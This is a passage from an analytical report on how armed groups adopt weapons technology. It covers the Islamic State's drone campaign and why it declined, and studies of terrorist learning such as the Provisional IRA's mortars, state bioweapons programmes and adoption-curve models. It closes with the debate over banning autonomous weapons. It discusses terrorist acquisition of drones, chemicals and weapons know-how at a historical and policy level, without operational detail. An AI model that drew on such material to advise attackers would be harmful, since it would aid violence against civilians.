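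A few buyers ordered the Islamic State's chemicals in bulk, and Conflict Armament Research thinks companies and police might have interrupted those purchases, particularly in 2015, if they had spotted the buyers earlier. The group's quadcopters, however, came through scattered retail sales. One distributor told investigators that at the height of demand it was sending about 100 quadcopters a month to a single retailer, so a few bought for the group would hardly have stood out.

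Conflict Armament Research warns that its cases may not be representative. Its tracing shows that the Islamic State depended on civilian goods from many places, but not how many drones the group bought or what share came through any one channel. Without those numbers, nobody can estimate how much closing a channel would have reduced the attacks.

### What ended the surge

Several things that could have ended the surge happened within a few months of each other.

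| Date | Reported drone activity | Pressure on the group |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Planning and early trials | Coalition strike kills one of the two brothers; police in Britain and Bangladesh arrest associates |
| October 2016 | First deaths | Battle for Mosul begins |
| January 2017 | About one sighting a day | Fighting in Mosul continues |
| Spring 2017 | 60 to more than 100 attacks a month | Drone manufacturer DJI blocks flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria |
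| June to August 2017 | Several attacks a day near Raqqa in June | Iraq retakes Mosul; airstrikes hit drone depots, workshops and pilot schools |
| September 2017 | Seven sightings by US-backed forces | Strikes kill three drone specialists; police in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark arrest suspected suppliers |
| October 2017 | Two drones destroy an ammunition store | Group continues to lose ground |

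The arrests of September 2017 came too late to explain the decline. The group's drones had already become rare by 22 September, when Spanish police caught the surviving brother and police in Bangladesh arrested eleven people. The earlier action, in December 2015, does not explain the decline either, because the surge began ten months afterward. Removing part of one network evidently did not prevent the attacks, although it may have reduced their number or delayed them. Other channels may have closed between the two actions without anyone reporting it.

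A general shortage of drones is not a good explanation either. GTTAC, which keeps a database of terrorist incidents, has recorded a steady increase in drone attacks by non-state groups since 2018. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *ISIS's use of drones in Syria and Iraq* reports that in December 2018 the Syrian army displayed two drones seized from the Islamic State, one still in its original packaging. The packaged drone may have been old stock, but it suggests that the group had drones it was not using.

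Better defences probably contributed to the decline. DJI's restrictions did not stop the attacks at once, since fighters near Raqqa were still reporting several a day in June. American counter-drone equipment reached the front gradually and protected only the places where it was installed. Nobody has published figures on how many drones each defence brought down, so its share of the decline is unknown. Troops still see the drones they jam or shoot down, so these defences should reduce successful attacks before they reduce sightings. The fall in sightings means that the group was launching fewer drones, or at least fewer near US-backed forces. Defences could have caused that only indirectly, by using up the group's drones or persuading it that flights were no longer worthwhile.

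American officials credited airstrikes with the decline. They reported that strikes in the summer of 2017 destroyed several depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing drones. CENTCOM's *Strikes Kill ISIS Drone Experts* (2017) announced that strikes between 12 and 14 September had killed three more specialists and destroyed a research workshop, and said this would greatly disrupt the programme. However, the coalition was judging its own success, and the September strikes came after most of the decline. The summer strikes fit the timing much better, but the loss of Mosul fits it too.

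The loss of Mosul deprived the group of its best workshops and of tax revenue, and ended a long urban battle in which drones had been especially useful. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Insurgents Again* argues that the group then deliberately saved its forces and moved from holding territory to insurgency, a shift its leaders had been predicting since May 2016. Small cells in hiding have fewer opportunities to fly drones over a front line, however many they own. Conflict Armament Research says that the supply chains it studied did not rely on territorial control. If that was also true of drones, the group lost its workshops and much of its use for drones before it lost the ability to buy them. But this judgement rests mainly on evidence about chemicals and components, and investigators understand the supply of drones least.

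The attack on the ammunition store in Deir ez-Zor is weak evidence that the group's drone capability depended more on territory than on experts. The group was still fighting in the city, and the attack came the month after the coalition killed the three specialists in the same province, so their deaths had not ended the capability there. But this is only one attack, and the group may have prepared it before they were killed.

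The evidence therefore makes the late arrests and a worldwide shortage unlikely causes, but it does not show how much lost territory, airstrikes and the turn to insurgency each contributed. These three happened in the same months and were connected, since airstrikes helped ground forces take the cities and losing the cities forced the change of strategy. The case also does not show what cutting off supplies would have done, because there is no sign that anyone did so while the Mosul workshops were still running. Finding out would require a group that keeps its territory and workshops while drones become harder to buy, which is closer to what happened later in Myanmar.

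## 2001 to 2026: research on how armed groups learn to use technology

Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons for about six years without a known victim, whereas the Islamic State went from its first drone killings to dozens of drone bombings a month in about half a year. Since 2001 researchers have proposed several general explanations for why some armed groups master a technology and others don't. They disagree most about early failure, which some see as evidence of a barrier and others as the first stage of learning. The same disagreement comes up whenever an attacker uses a chatbot clumsily.

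### Borrowing from the study of companies

In 2001 Brian Jackson, who later led RAND's main study of the subject, used research on how firms adopt new technology to work out what would help or hinder a terrorist group in doing the same. His factors included the nature of the technology, the group's contacts with people who already understand it, its leadership and structure, its money and staff, its surroundings, and how long it has existed. Jackson treated the decision to seek a technology and the ability to absorb it as separate problems. A terrorist group, like a firm, can buy a machine that its members never learn to run.

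In *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a RAND study for the US National Institute of Justice, Jackson and his colleagues reviewed management research, interviewed police and intelligence officers, and examined five very different organisations: Aum Shinrikyo, the Provisional IRA, Hezbollah, the South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah, and the radical environmental movement. They divided organisational learning into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it (for example, working out why early attempts failed), distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it so that it isn't lost when members leave.

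Dividing learning up this way helps show where it failed. Aum acquired plenty of information, but flattery of its leader got in the way of interpreting the results. The Islamic State's drone pilots filled in flight forms, which stored and distributed what each pilot had found out. Jackson's team also distinguished explicit knowledge, which a group can get fairly easily from a willing source, from tacit knowledge. They argued that a group that cannot learn has to be lucky enough to have recruited people who already have the right skills.

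The study is a poor guide to how often groups fail. The team deliberately picked successful learners, because those groups worried governments most, and counted a change as learning only if the group benefited. Both choices suit a police force that wants to know how dangerous organisations improve, but they leave out organisations that tried something new, failed and returned to their old methods. Even for the five groups in the study, all of which analysts had watched for years, the team found it hard to see how leaders interpreted results and made decisions.

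### The Provisional IRA's long apprenticeship

The best example of a group improving its own production is the Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969 until the ceasefires of the 1990s. Early in its campaign, it decided to make its own mortars because stronger defences at military bases and police stations had made its usual weapons less effective. According to RAND, the early versions threw shells far off course, sometimes into residential areas and schools, where they killed and maimed civilians. Shells that reached their targets often failed to explode, and some of the mortars killed the members firing them.

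The Provisional IRA persisted with its mortars. Its engineers watched how each version performed, identified the faults and issued a new one, and some of its cells came to specialise in the weapon. In 1985, about fifteen years after the group was founded, a mortar attack on the police station at Newry killed nine officers. In 1991 the group fired mortars at the Prime Minister's residence in Downing Street.

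Ackerman (2016), in *The Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Development of Mortars*, found that the group kept developing mortars for almost all of its operational life. He attributes its success to good organisational practices and to access to materials, expertise and places to work. A central headquarters coordinated the most prominent attacks, with brigades and battalions under it, so lessons from one unit could reach the others. The group also had machine shops and safe houses, and it could retain some of an engineer's knowledge after losing him. A lone attacker with the same early results would probably have been dead or in prison before trying a second version.

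It is less clear why the Provisional IRA made its own mortars. Ackerman also directed *Designing Danger*, a set of case studies from START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. It covers the Provisional IRA alongside the submarines of the Colombian rebel group FARC, the radio network of the Mexican crime group Los Zetas, the tunnels dug by Hamas, and other projects. Ackerman suggests that groups are most likely to attempt complex engineering when their situation changes, their existing equipment cannot cope, and they cannot get what they need from outside. He thinks this was arguably a key driver for the Provisional IRA. Jackson's team, however, wrote that the group could have looked for mortars on the international arms market but chose to build them.

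If Ackerman is right, a policy of denying a group finished weapons can push the group to make its own instead. On the RAND account, the Provisional IRA might have made weapons anyway. Neither account shows how often groups under this pressure succeed in making weapons, and those without workshops, or without years to spend in them, may have to go without.

Ackerman's *Comparative analysis of VNSA complex engineering efforts* (2016) lists five traits that may distinguish the groups likely to manage complex engineering projects. These groups take risks, commit substantial resources for a long time, have a specialised unit in a fairly secure place, persevere after setbacks, and have expertise or can easily get it. Ackerman offers the traits as hypotheses, to be used only if later research confirms them. Perseverance is the weakest predictor of the five because every group that succeeded after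 setbacks must have persevered, so the trait partly restates the result. The secure location and the long commitment are more useful because an outsider can sometimes observe them in advance.

### Why states with money and scientists also struggled

Another body of research studies state weapons programmes, which have far more money, space and staff than any terrorist group. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) argued that these programmes ran into problems despite their resources, largely because of how people organised and managed the work. Secrecy made these problems worse.

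She later expanded the article into a book, which Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. The book draws on interviews with participants in the Soviet and American programmes and on two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan. The United States spent almost three decades on biological weapons and built a complete system for research, production and testing, but never got a weapon that met its military's needs. Repeated reorganisation, poor coordination and low priority held the programme back. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages and secrecy led staff to focus on following procedures and even to fake results. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Aum, the smallest of the book's cases, lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

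Kathleen Vogel, who studies the social side of science, criticises threat assessments that concentrate on technical factors and leave out the setting in which people do the work. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, she applied this criticism to the fear that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile countries or terrorists. *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) examined how the tacit knowledge of scientists from a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan might erode over time. If skill fades without practice and belongs partly to a team, a scientist who emigrates takes only some of it with him. But Vogel also pointed out that governments had no good measure of this erosion. An official could not have said whether a particular scientist was still dangerous after five years away from the laboratory.

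The political scientist Jacques Hymans, writing with Eden and colleagues, praised the book but considered it a serious gap that Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success. Armies want weapons that have predictable effects and do not endanger their own troops, but a programme can miss that standard and still be very dangerous. Hymans cites the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which he thinks might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Some of the book's failures are therefore failures to meet military requirements, and a terrorist group might settle for less. South Africa's programme, which the book treats as a failure, supplied the assassination weapons that were its main assignment.

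Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria if its managers were so bad. He tentatively suggests that the programme was so large and fragmented that its scientists could avoid complete control from Moscow, whereas Iraqi scientists could not escape Saddam Hussein's control. If he is right, terrorists can take little encouragement from the Soviet example, because a cell of a dozen people working under one leader is much closer to the Iraqi case.

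None of these objections led Hymans to doubt the main conclusion. In 2016, before chatbots could answer technical questions, he dismissed the idea of a lone terrorist making a weapon of mass destruction in his basement as "a complete Hollywood fantasy". Revill and Jefferson had already argued in 2014 that information and communications technology was partly eroding some forms of tacit knowledge, and Brent and McKelvey now make a much stronger claim of the same kind about AI. The state programmes remain good evidence that bad management can waste expertise, but they are less informative about a small group that has few experts to manage and gets technical advice from AI instead.

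### The adoption curve and the Halle attack

Most of this work makes armed groups look slow and prone to failure. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, warned against taking too much comfort from that. They proposed a technology adoption curve with four stages:

1. In early adoption, a group tries a new consumer technology and does badly with it.
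2. In iteration, the companies that sell the technology improve it for their ordinary customers, and the group benefits too.
3. In breakthrough, the group's success rate rises sharply.
4. In competition, companies and governments develop countermeasures and the two sides adapt to each other, with no certain winner.

They compare the first stage to a company releasing an unfinished product to learn from its customers. On this view, it is a mistake to dismiss an early attempt as a failure.

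Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, applied the curve to an attack in the German city of Halle. On 9 October 2019, a gunman tried to enter a synagogue during Yom Kippur, carrying homemade weapons with some 3D-printed parts. He had written that he wanted to prove such weapons were viable. The weapons jammed three times, which probably saved many lives, but he killed two people nearby. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues thought observers might make the mistake of dismissing the homemade weapons because they had failed.

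The warning is reasonable, but Halle is an odd example of learning. The gunman acted alone and the police caught him the same day, so he had no chance to improve. Other people would have to carry out any later stages, starting with his published account but none of his practice. The Provisional IRA's headquarters existed to make that kind of transfer of knowledge easier.

The curve's history of drones has the same feature. Its example of early adoption is Aum's crashed helicopters in 1994. Its example of iteration is Rezwan Ferdaus, an American arrested in 2011 over a plot to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with model aircraft, and its example of breakthrough is the Islamic State. There is no sign that these three learned from one another. The improvement between 1994 and 2014 came mainly from manufacturers, who made small aircraft cheap, reliable and easy to fly, and the Islamic State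 then bought those aircraft.

On this reading, the curve conflicts less with the research on tacit knowledge than it first appears to. Companies build their skill into the quadcopters they sell, but there is no consumer version of a biological weapon for them to improve. The curve should therefore fit best where an attacker can use a finished commercial product more or less as sold, and worst where he has to make the weapon himself. Homemade guns fall somewhere in between, because companies have improved 3D printers but a printer's owner still has to produce a gun that works.

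The 2019 report's other case study, on social media, involves no manufacturing but resembles AI advice. Islamic State members in Syria coached attackers abroad over the internet, a role the report calls the "virtual plotter". The first to become well known was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker, and nearly all his recruits were arrested. Later plotters were more careful and more successful. In July 2016 one of them exchanged messages with a nervous bomber in Germany until moments before the attack, which wounded 15 people and killed only the bomber. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues believe the man might have backed out without this contact. The plotter strengthened the bomber's resolve rather than giving him technical knowledge, and tests of a chatbot's scientific accuracy would not detect that kind of help.

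In 2019 Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues expected armed groups to use AI in recruitment, finance, surveillance and attack planning. Chatbots are consumer products too, and companies keep improving them for everyone. If the curve holds for AI, an attacker's poor results with one year's model don't reliably predict what the next attacker will get from a later one. The later model would give better advice, but the attacker would still need the same parts, workshop and practice.

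### How many groups never leave the first stage

The adoption curve describes groups that kept going. Forecasting what a group will do after its first failure also requires knowing how many others gave up, ran out of money or went to prison at that point. In a hypothetical set of fifty groups that each try a new technology and fail, forty stop there, and eight of the ten that continue become proficient. A study of only those ten would find that 80% became proficient, but the chance that a group will become proficient, estimated just after its first failure, is 8 in 50, or 16%.

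Nobody has counted how many groups reach the later stages, but data on drone attacks give a rough idea of how few do. *From Targeted to Targeters* (2021) summarises work by Haugstvedt and Jacobsen, who found 440 cases of armed groups using drones in attacks, almost all of them between August 2016 and March 2020. The Islamic State and the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, accounted for 80.7% of them. Only eleven other groups had carried out any, although hobby drones had by then been on sale around the world for years. The count draws partly on Waters's log of attacks that the Islamic State itself publicised, so it may overstate that group's share, but correcting for this would not add many groups.

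In their 2019 report, Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues call the curve a frequently repeated pattern rather than a law that makes success inevitable. They also allow that some groups do brilliantly at first and then disappoint. With these qualifications, the curve predicts little. A group that fails and then improves fits it, and the report allows for exceptions when a group fails and gives up or succeeds at once. The curve is more useful for reminding analysts not to ignore a bungled attack than for estimating what will follow.

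### Long plateaus, short bursts

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, who had both studied the Islamic State's drones, gave a different account in 2025. Dass notes in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2026) that they see drone terrorism as punctuated by bursts of innovation that other groups then copy. They took the idea from evolutionary biology, where some species seem to change little for long periods and then change quickly. In their account, armed groups experimented with drones from the 1990s to 2014 without much success, apart from a few with state backing. The Islamic State then produced a burst of innovation between 2014 and 2018. After that, innovation plateaued again, as many groups took up similar methods and few went beyond them. They expect the war in Ukraine to set off another burst.

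The two accounts imply different warning signs. If adoption follows a curve, the warning sign is a group's own clumsy experiments. If change comes in bursts, those experiments may go on for twenty years without leading anywhere, and the warning sign is an outside event, such as a new kind of consumer product or a war in which somebody else develops the technology. For drones, at least, the record before 2014 fits the second account better. But both accounts rely heavily on the Islamic State's breakthrough, and one burst is not enough to show that bursts are the general rule.

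Methods have plateaued even though GTTAC has recorded a steady rise in attacks since 2018. That rise is compatible with more groups doing roughly what the Islamic State did in 2017. Some early evidence supports the predicted new burst. Dass reports that armed groups in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, already use a type of drone that first appeared in the war in Ukraine.

Dass, a researcher in Singapore, proposes a model based on conditions instead of a sequence. The internal conditions are the group's goals, leaders and ideology, its technical ability, and its access to hardware, which depends on money and territory. The three external conditions are technological developments elsewhere in the world, the transfer of knowledge, and adversity. Several of these conditions combined in al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Its leader, Khaled Batarfi, turned to drones in 2023 because the group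 was in decline and he wanted to restore its image, and the Houthis helped him get them.

Dass regards knowledge transfer as the most important outside factor, and his examples support the research on tacit knowledge. In late 2024 the Islamic State's leadership sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin to teach its West African branch to operate drones. Specialists from that branch later went to the Sahel, where they probably helped with an attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, in January 2026. Some of this knowledge also spreads through social media, and the leadership could have sent videos and manuals instead. Its choice to send trainers suggests that it thought teaching in person was worth the risk, although it may have had other reasons, such as keeping control of a distant branch.

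The model is less helpful for prediction. Dass does not say how much each condition matters or which ones a group can do without. He also follows a definition that counts an idea as an innovation only when a group carries it out, which excludes failures before the analysis begins, as RAND's definition of learning did. Adversity is hard to use as a predictor because a shortage of weapons may force one group to improvise and put another out of action. Dass recommends cutting supply routes but also lists shortages among the things that drive innovation. Both can be right, but his model can't be used to predict whether a shortage would do more to hinder a given group or to make it innovate.

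### Getting drones and doing more with them

*From Targeted to Targeters* is a master's thesis from the National Intelligence University, which trains staff for American intelligence agencies. The government removed the student's name before releasing it. The thesis examines drone use by the Kurdistan Workers' Party, the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), and Boko Haram in Nigeria. It places each group on a spectrum that runs from using drones only for observation, through using armed drones, to complex operations such as flying many at once. The student took three factors, simplicity, supply and scale, from Rassler's study of the Islamic State, and concluded that a group needs all of them to reach complex operations. The three cases suggested that acquiring drones was easy but that technological limitations made it difficult to expand their use, a distinction that the other accounts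 tend to blur.

This fits the earlier evidence well. A group can buy a few drones commercially, but a lack of skill or organisation begins to matter when it wants to do more with them. That drones are easy to acquire is less certain than that they are hard to use in more advanced ways, because the thesis lists how groups acquire drones and raise money for them as gaps in existing research.

Although it found that expansion was difficult, the thesis predicted in July 2021 that terrorist drones would grow from a niche threat into a mainstream one within five years. It based this partly on a calculation that attacks had risen by 1,712.5%. That figure compares about 435 attacks, nearly all from 2016 to 2020, with an earlier list of 24 incidents going back to 1994. The older list included failed and foiled attempts, and different researchers compiled the two lists using different methods. Drone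 attacks certainly increased enormously, but the percentage is far more precise than the data allow.

The five years ended in July 2026, and the forecast looks about half right. Dass describes jihadist groups using drones in Somalia, Nigeria, the Sahel, Yemen and Pakistan, so their use has spread. Yet Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage judged in 2025 that most groups, apart from the Houthis, were still roughly where the Islamic State and al-Qaeda had been between 2015 and 2017. Acquisition became common but expansion remained unusual, as the thesis's own case studies would have suggested.

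HTS is the important exception. Its drone unit played a key part in the campaign that took Damascus in 2024, after what Dass describes as more than ten years of research, development and training. The group also governed part of north-western Syria for much of that time. Like the Provisional IRA, it had a lasting organisation, a place to work and many years to practise.

### Groups with a state behind them

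Several of the most capable groups in this literature relied heavily on a government to overcome manufacturing barriers. Hezbollah is the clearest case. Iran, which has made drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s, helped Hezbollah obtain working drones, and Iranian officials have openly acknowledged sharing the technology. Even so, Hezbollah's progress was slow. It probably began its programme in the late 1990s and first flew a drone into Israeli airspace in 2004. During the 2006 war it launched at least three, and Israel shot all of them down.

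The Houthis, also known as Ansar Allah, now use long-range drones that no group without state support has matched. Dass attributes their advanced drones to their ties with Iran. Their record shows what a movement with territory and fighters can do once a state has supplied designs, parts and training. It is very weak evidence about whether a group without that help could do the same, and no evidence about what a lone attacker could do.

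Analysts who pool all armed groups can easily miss how much the evidence depends on two of them. The Houthis are one of the two groups that carried out four-fifths of the drone attacks Haugstvedt and Jacobsen counted. Without the Houthis, the evidence that non-state actors could attack with drones on a large scale before 2020 comes overwhelmingly from the Islamic State, which had captured factories and the large city of Mosul. According to *From Targeted to Targeters*, the only success before the Islamic State in the list of 24 earlier incidents was a reconnaissance flight by Hezbollah.

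Armed groups do not always divide clearly into those with state support and those without. Libya shipped arms to the Provisional IRA in the 1980s, although the group made its own mortars. Weapons and expertise have also passed from the Houthis to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, to al-Shabaab in Somalia and even to the Islamic State's Somali branch, despite their ideological differences. No government set out to arm those three groups, but some of what they now use came from a state's factories. Anyone citing a group's drones as proof that the barriers have fallen therefore needs to know who made the drones and who taught the group to fly them.

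## 2015 to 2026: would banning the manufacture of autonomous weapons limit terrorists?

Some AI researchers want governments to create a manufacturing barrier on purpose. Since 2015 they have campaigned for an international ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. One of their arguments is that terrorists could not get such weapons in large numbers if no arms company made them.

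### The open letter and "Slaughterbots"

The campaign's best-known early text is the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. More than 34,000 people have signed it. The letter predicted that if one major military power pressed ahead with autonomous weapons, others would follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that because they need no costly or rare raw materials, every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would eventually reach the black market and terrorists.

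The letter assumes that terrorists would buy autonomous weapons from the arms industry rather than make them, so a ban would protect the public by keeping the factories from opening. But because these weapons need no scarce raw materials, inspectors would have no equivalent of uranium to track, which makes a ban harder to enforce.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped launch the letter and later decided that the public needed to see the problem. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he had written a one-page outline for a short film, which the Future of Life Institute funded. The film, "Slaughterbots", premiered at United Nations talks in Geneva in November 2017. In it, the head of an arms company shows off a tiny drone that kills selected people, and unknown attackers then use such drones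 against the US Congress and university students. Russell recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that many of his colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

Russell (2022) gives the fullest version of the argument about terrorists in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*. He concedes that there is "no obvious way" to stop people using small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons, and thinks these might raise the casualties of an atrocity from tens to hundreds. He is much more worried about swarms that could cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions. He expects the software to spread whatever governments do, so they can control only the physical machines.

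### The argument in three premises

The case for a ban, as far as it concerns terrorists, depends on three premises:

1. Attacks that kill very large numbers of people need many devices.
2. Making many devices requires industrial production.
3. A treaty can stop that production.

Autonomy removes the need for pilots. If every drone needs its own pilot, a group with 30 pilots and 200 working drones can fly only 30 at once. If the drones were autonomous, it could fly all 200. A group with 30 pilots and 20 drones could fly only 20 in either case. Neither group could launch 10,000 without thousands more drones. If Russell is right that autonomy will remove the shortage of pilots, the supply of drones will limit attacks more than it does now.

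Testing the first premise would take figures on casualties per device, ideally from attacks on civilians. The Islamic State's record supports the premise somewhat, because its drone bombings killed few people even at their peak in 2017. Most of the targets were soldiers, though, and unprotected crowds might fare worse. The premise is weaker for attacks on property. Two of the group's drones destroyed a large ammunition store in 2017, and Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb severely damaged or destroyed dozens of Russian aircraft in June 2025. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* puts the losses from that operation in the billions of dollars.

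The second premise is almost certainly true of the drones themselves, since nobody builds 10,000 by hand. But the factories that make them already exist and serve civilians. Russell notes that aerobatic displays with more than 3,000 drones have become routine at corporate events. A ban on weapons would therefore matter only if turning thousands of civilian drones into weapons also required something like a factory, which a group could not easily run unnoticed. The best evidence would be a record of groups with workshops, showing how many drones they converted and what stopped them from converting more. The Islamic State had quality inspectors and factories it had captured, but it managed only about a hundred drone attacks a month. That fits the premise, but a shortage of pilots or drones could equally have set the limit.

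The third premise requires evidence that the main producers would join a treaty, that inspectors could tell a banned weapon from a permitted one, and that few weapons would leak from countries that stayed out or cheated.

The argument also has a gap between its second and third premises. Terrorist groups today rely mostly on the civilian drone industry for industrial production, whereas a weapons treaty would stop production by arms companies. The treaty would limit terrorists only if civilian drones were a poor substitute for the banned weapons.

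### Scharre's reply and the answer to it

Paul Scharre of CNAS, the Washington think tank behind the Aum Shinrikyo study, had led the working group that produced the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In an article that CNAS excerpted in December 2017, he called the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed but considered four of the film's assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences against them exist, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He also argued that terrorists already had access to the underlying technology, so a ban would not take it away from them.

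Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long extracts from their reply. They pointed out that American companies were already mass-producing a small anti-personnel drone, the Switchblade, and that the US Air Force had released 103 unarmed micro-drones from three fighter jets in a 2016 demonstration. The war in Ukraine has since supported this part of their case, as both sides now use small armed drones in huge numbers. Scharre might rightly answer that those armies want battlefield weapons rather than weapons of mass destruction, but a drone made for the front can still end up on the black market.

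In discussing defences, Russell and his co-authors cited the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that after 40,000 bomber sorties against major cities, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective, which was worse than at the start. The example shows that a country may not find a defence quickly even when it has every reason to. But it is weak evidence about drones, which armies can already jam or shoot down in some places. Russell notes, however, that a weapon with no communication link can't be jammed in the same way.

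They also argued that mass-produced autonomous drones would probably cost less than assault rifles, and that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion might have bought millions of them on the black market. Two million drones at $1,000 each would have used the entire budget. But the group's records show it spending only thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, and even $9,000 a month would be less than 0.01% of its annual budget. The records may be incomplete, and the group would presumably have spent more on a more effective weapon, but a group's total budget is still a poor guide to how many weapons it would buy.

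In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre acknowledged that non-state actors had recently carried out several attacks meant to overwhelm defences by numbers. One used 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and another used three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more such attacks. The Syrian attack still involved far fewer drones than the thousands in the film *Slaughterbots*.

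Both sides think that terrorists can get small quantities of the technology and that a treaty would not prevent this. They disagree about whether terrorists would get large quantities without a treaty, and whether a treaty would prevent that. Scharre relies on ordinary policing, export controls and the difficulty of organising a big attack. These have worked less well against groups backed by a government, such as Hezbollah and the Houthis. A treaty would limit a government's transfers to such groups only if that government joined and complied.

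### Civilian drones would stay on sale

The strongest objection to relying on a treaty is that shops would still sell drones and programmers would still publish software. *Moving Targets* argues that Operation Spiderweb used "commercial, commodity hardware and software that is available to everyone". That is true of the parts, but the operation was run by Ukraine's security service, which is part of a state at war, and terrorists cannot buy its organisation.

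Russell anticipates the objection by asking for more than a treaty. He wants makers of civilian drones to check who their customers are, limit where their products can fly and build in a way to disable them. He also wants governments to watch for anyone stockpiling parts or setting up an assembly line. His 2022 version therefore relies heavily on controls on civilian goods to prevent home-made swarms, while the treaty mainly prevents terrorists from buying finished weapons. He calls the civilian controls pointless if a group can buy from an arms manufacturer.

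Such monitoring can detect large purchases more easily than small ones, which supports Russell's decision to concentrate on scale. A few quadcopters bought for the Islamic State hardly stood out among the 100 or so that one retailer was receiving each month, but an order for 10,000 would have taken that retailer's whole supply for more than eight years. Judging whether restrictions on civilian drones reduce attacks in practice requires looking at the record of the wars since 2021.

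### The chemical weapons precedent

Russell points to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as models. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production of chemical weapons but still lets companies sell many chemicals that could be misused. An international body monitors the industry to detect diversion. So continued sales of civilian drones would not by themselves defeat a ban on autonomous weapons. The convention also requires member states to criminalize the banned activities. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise close legal gaps of the kind that protected Aum Shinrikyo's chemical plant.

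It is hard to tell how much the chemical treaty has limited terrorists. Aum's attacks came before it took effect. The Islamic State bought chemicals in bulk long afterwards, yet its chemical weapons remained crude. The treaty may have helped by leaving few military stocks to steal or buy, but a lack of skill would also explain why the weapons were crude.

The comparison with chemical weapons fails because a laboratory can identify a banned chemical from a sample, whereas an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may differ only in their software. Relatively few buyers also need industrial chemicals by the tonne, while hobbyists, farmers and film crews all buy drones.

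The third difference is military value. In a presentation for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argued that the weapons governments agree to ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. They thought it would be best if nobody ever developed "killer robots", but that too many already existed and they were too useful for a ban to win support. They recommended limits on use, development and autonomy instead. Russell's example of biological weapons partly counters this argument. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that these would become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and President Nixon gave them up in 1969 because he had come to believe they would reduce American security. A government may therefore renounce a weapon it could use if it fears the weapon's spread more. But the history of the American programme shows that biological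 weapons had never met the military's needs, so Nixon gave up less than a government would by renouncing drones.

A narrower ban might be easier to agree on. In late 2019 Tegmark hosted supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at his house, where they considered banning only those below a minimum weight and explosive payload. Armies could keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft but not swarms of small anti-personnel drones. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set a precedent by banning exploding ordnance below 400 grams. Russell thinks a ban like this would be better than nothing, but he expects manufacturers to push constantly against the limit and a black market to emerge. Inspectors could measure a drone's weight, but they would still need to determine whether a small one was autonomous.

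### Motive and capability

In *A Plague of Locusts?*, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2023) examined the threat of terrorist attacks with several drones, whether or not the drones coordinate with one another. They drew on research about terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, airpower, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. They assessed the threat by a group's motivation and capability, so a group that lacks either one poses little danger of this kind.

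They found several advantages that might attract a terrorist group to using many drones instead of one. Their shorter article, *Swarming Terror* (2022), concluded that terrorists could "quite easily acquire numerous drones" but would face considerable challenges in using them. They put mass casualties at the high end of the possible consequences.

If numerous drones are easy to acquire, as the study finds, then something other than supply keeps most groups from attacking with a dozen at once, and a ban on arms factories would not change that. But the study does not show that a group could acquire tens of thousands. It is also a theoretical assessment, made when there were few attacks to study, so it is a better guide to what a group would need than to how many groups have it.

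In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Kallenborn said that he had not found the counter-arguments in the exchange with Scharre convincing. He thinks a million drones could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though not as much as the largest nuclear weapons. He also said that autonomy had been the main limit on the size of swarms, because people cannot manage huge numbers of drones. That is probably right for an army with a large budget, but a terrorist group could not obtain a million drones even if it had the software.

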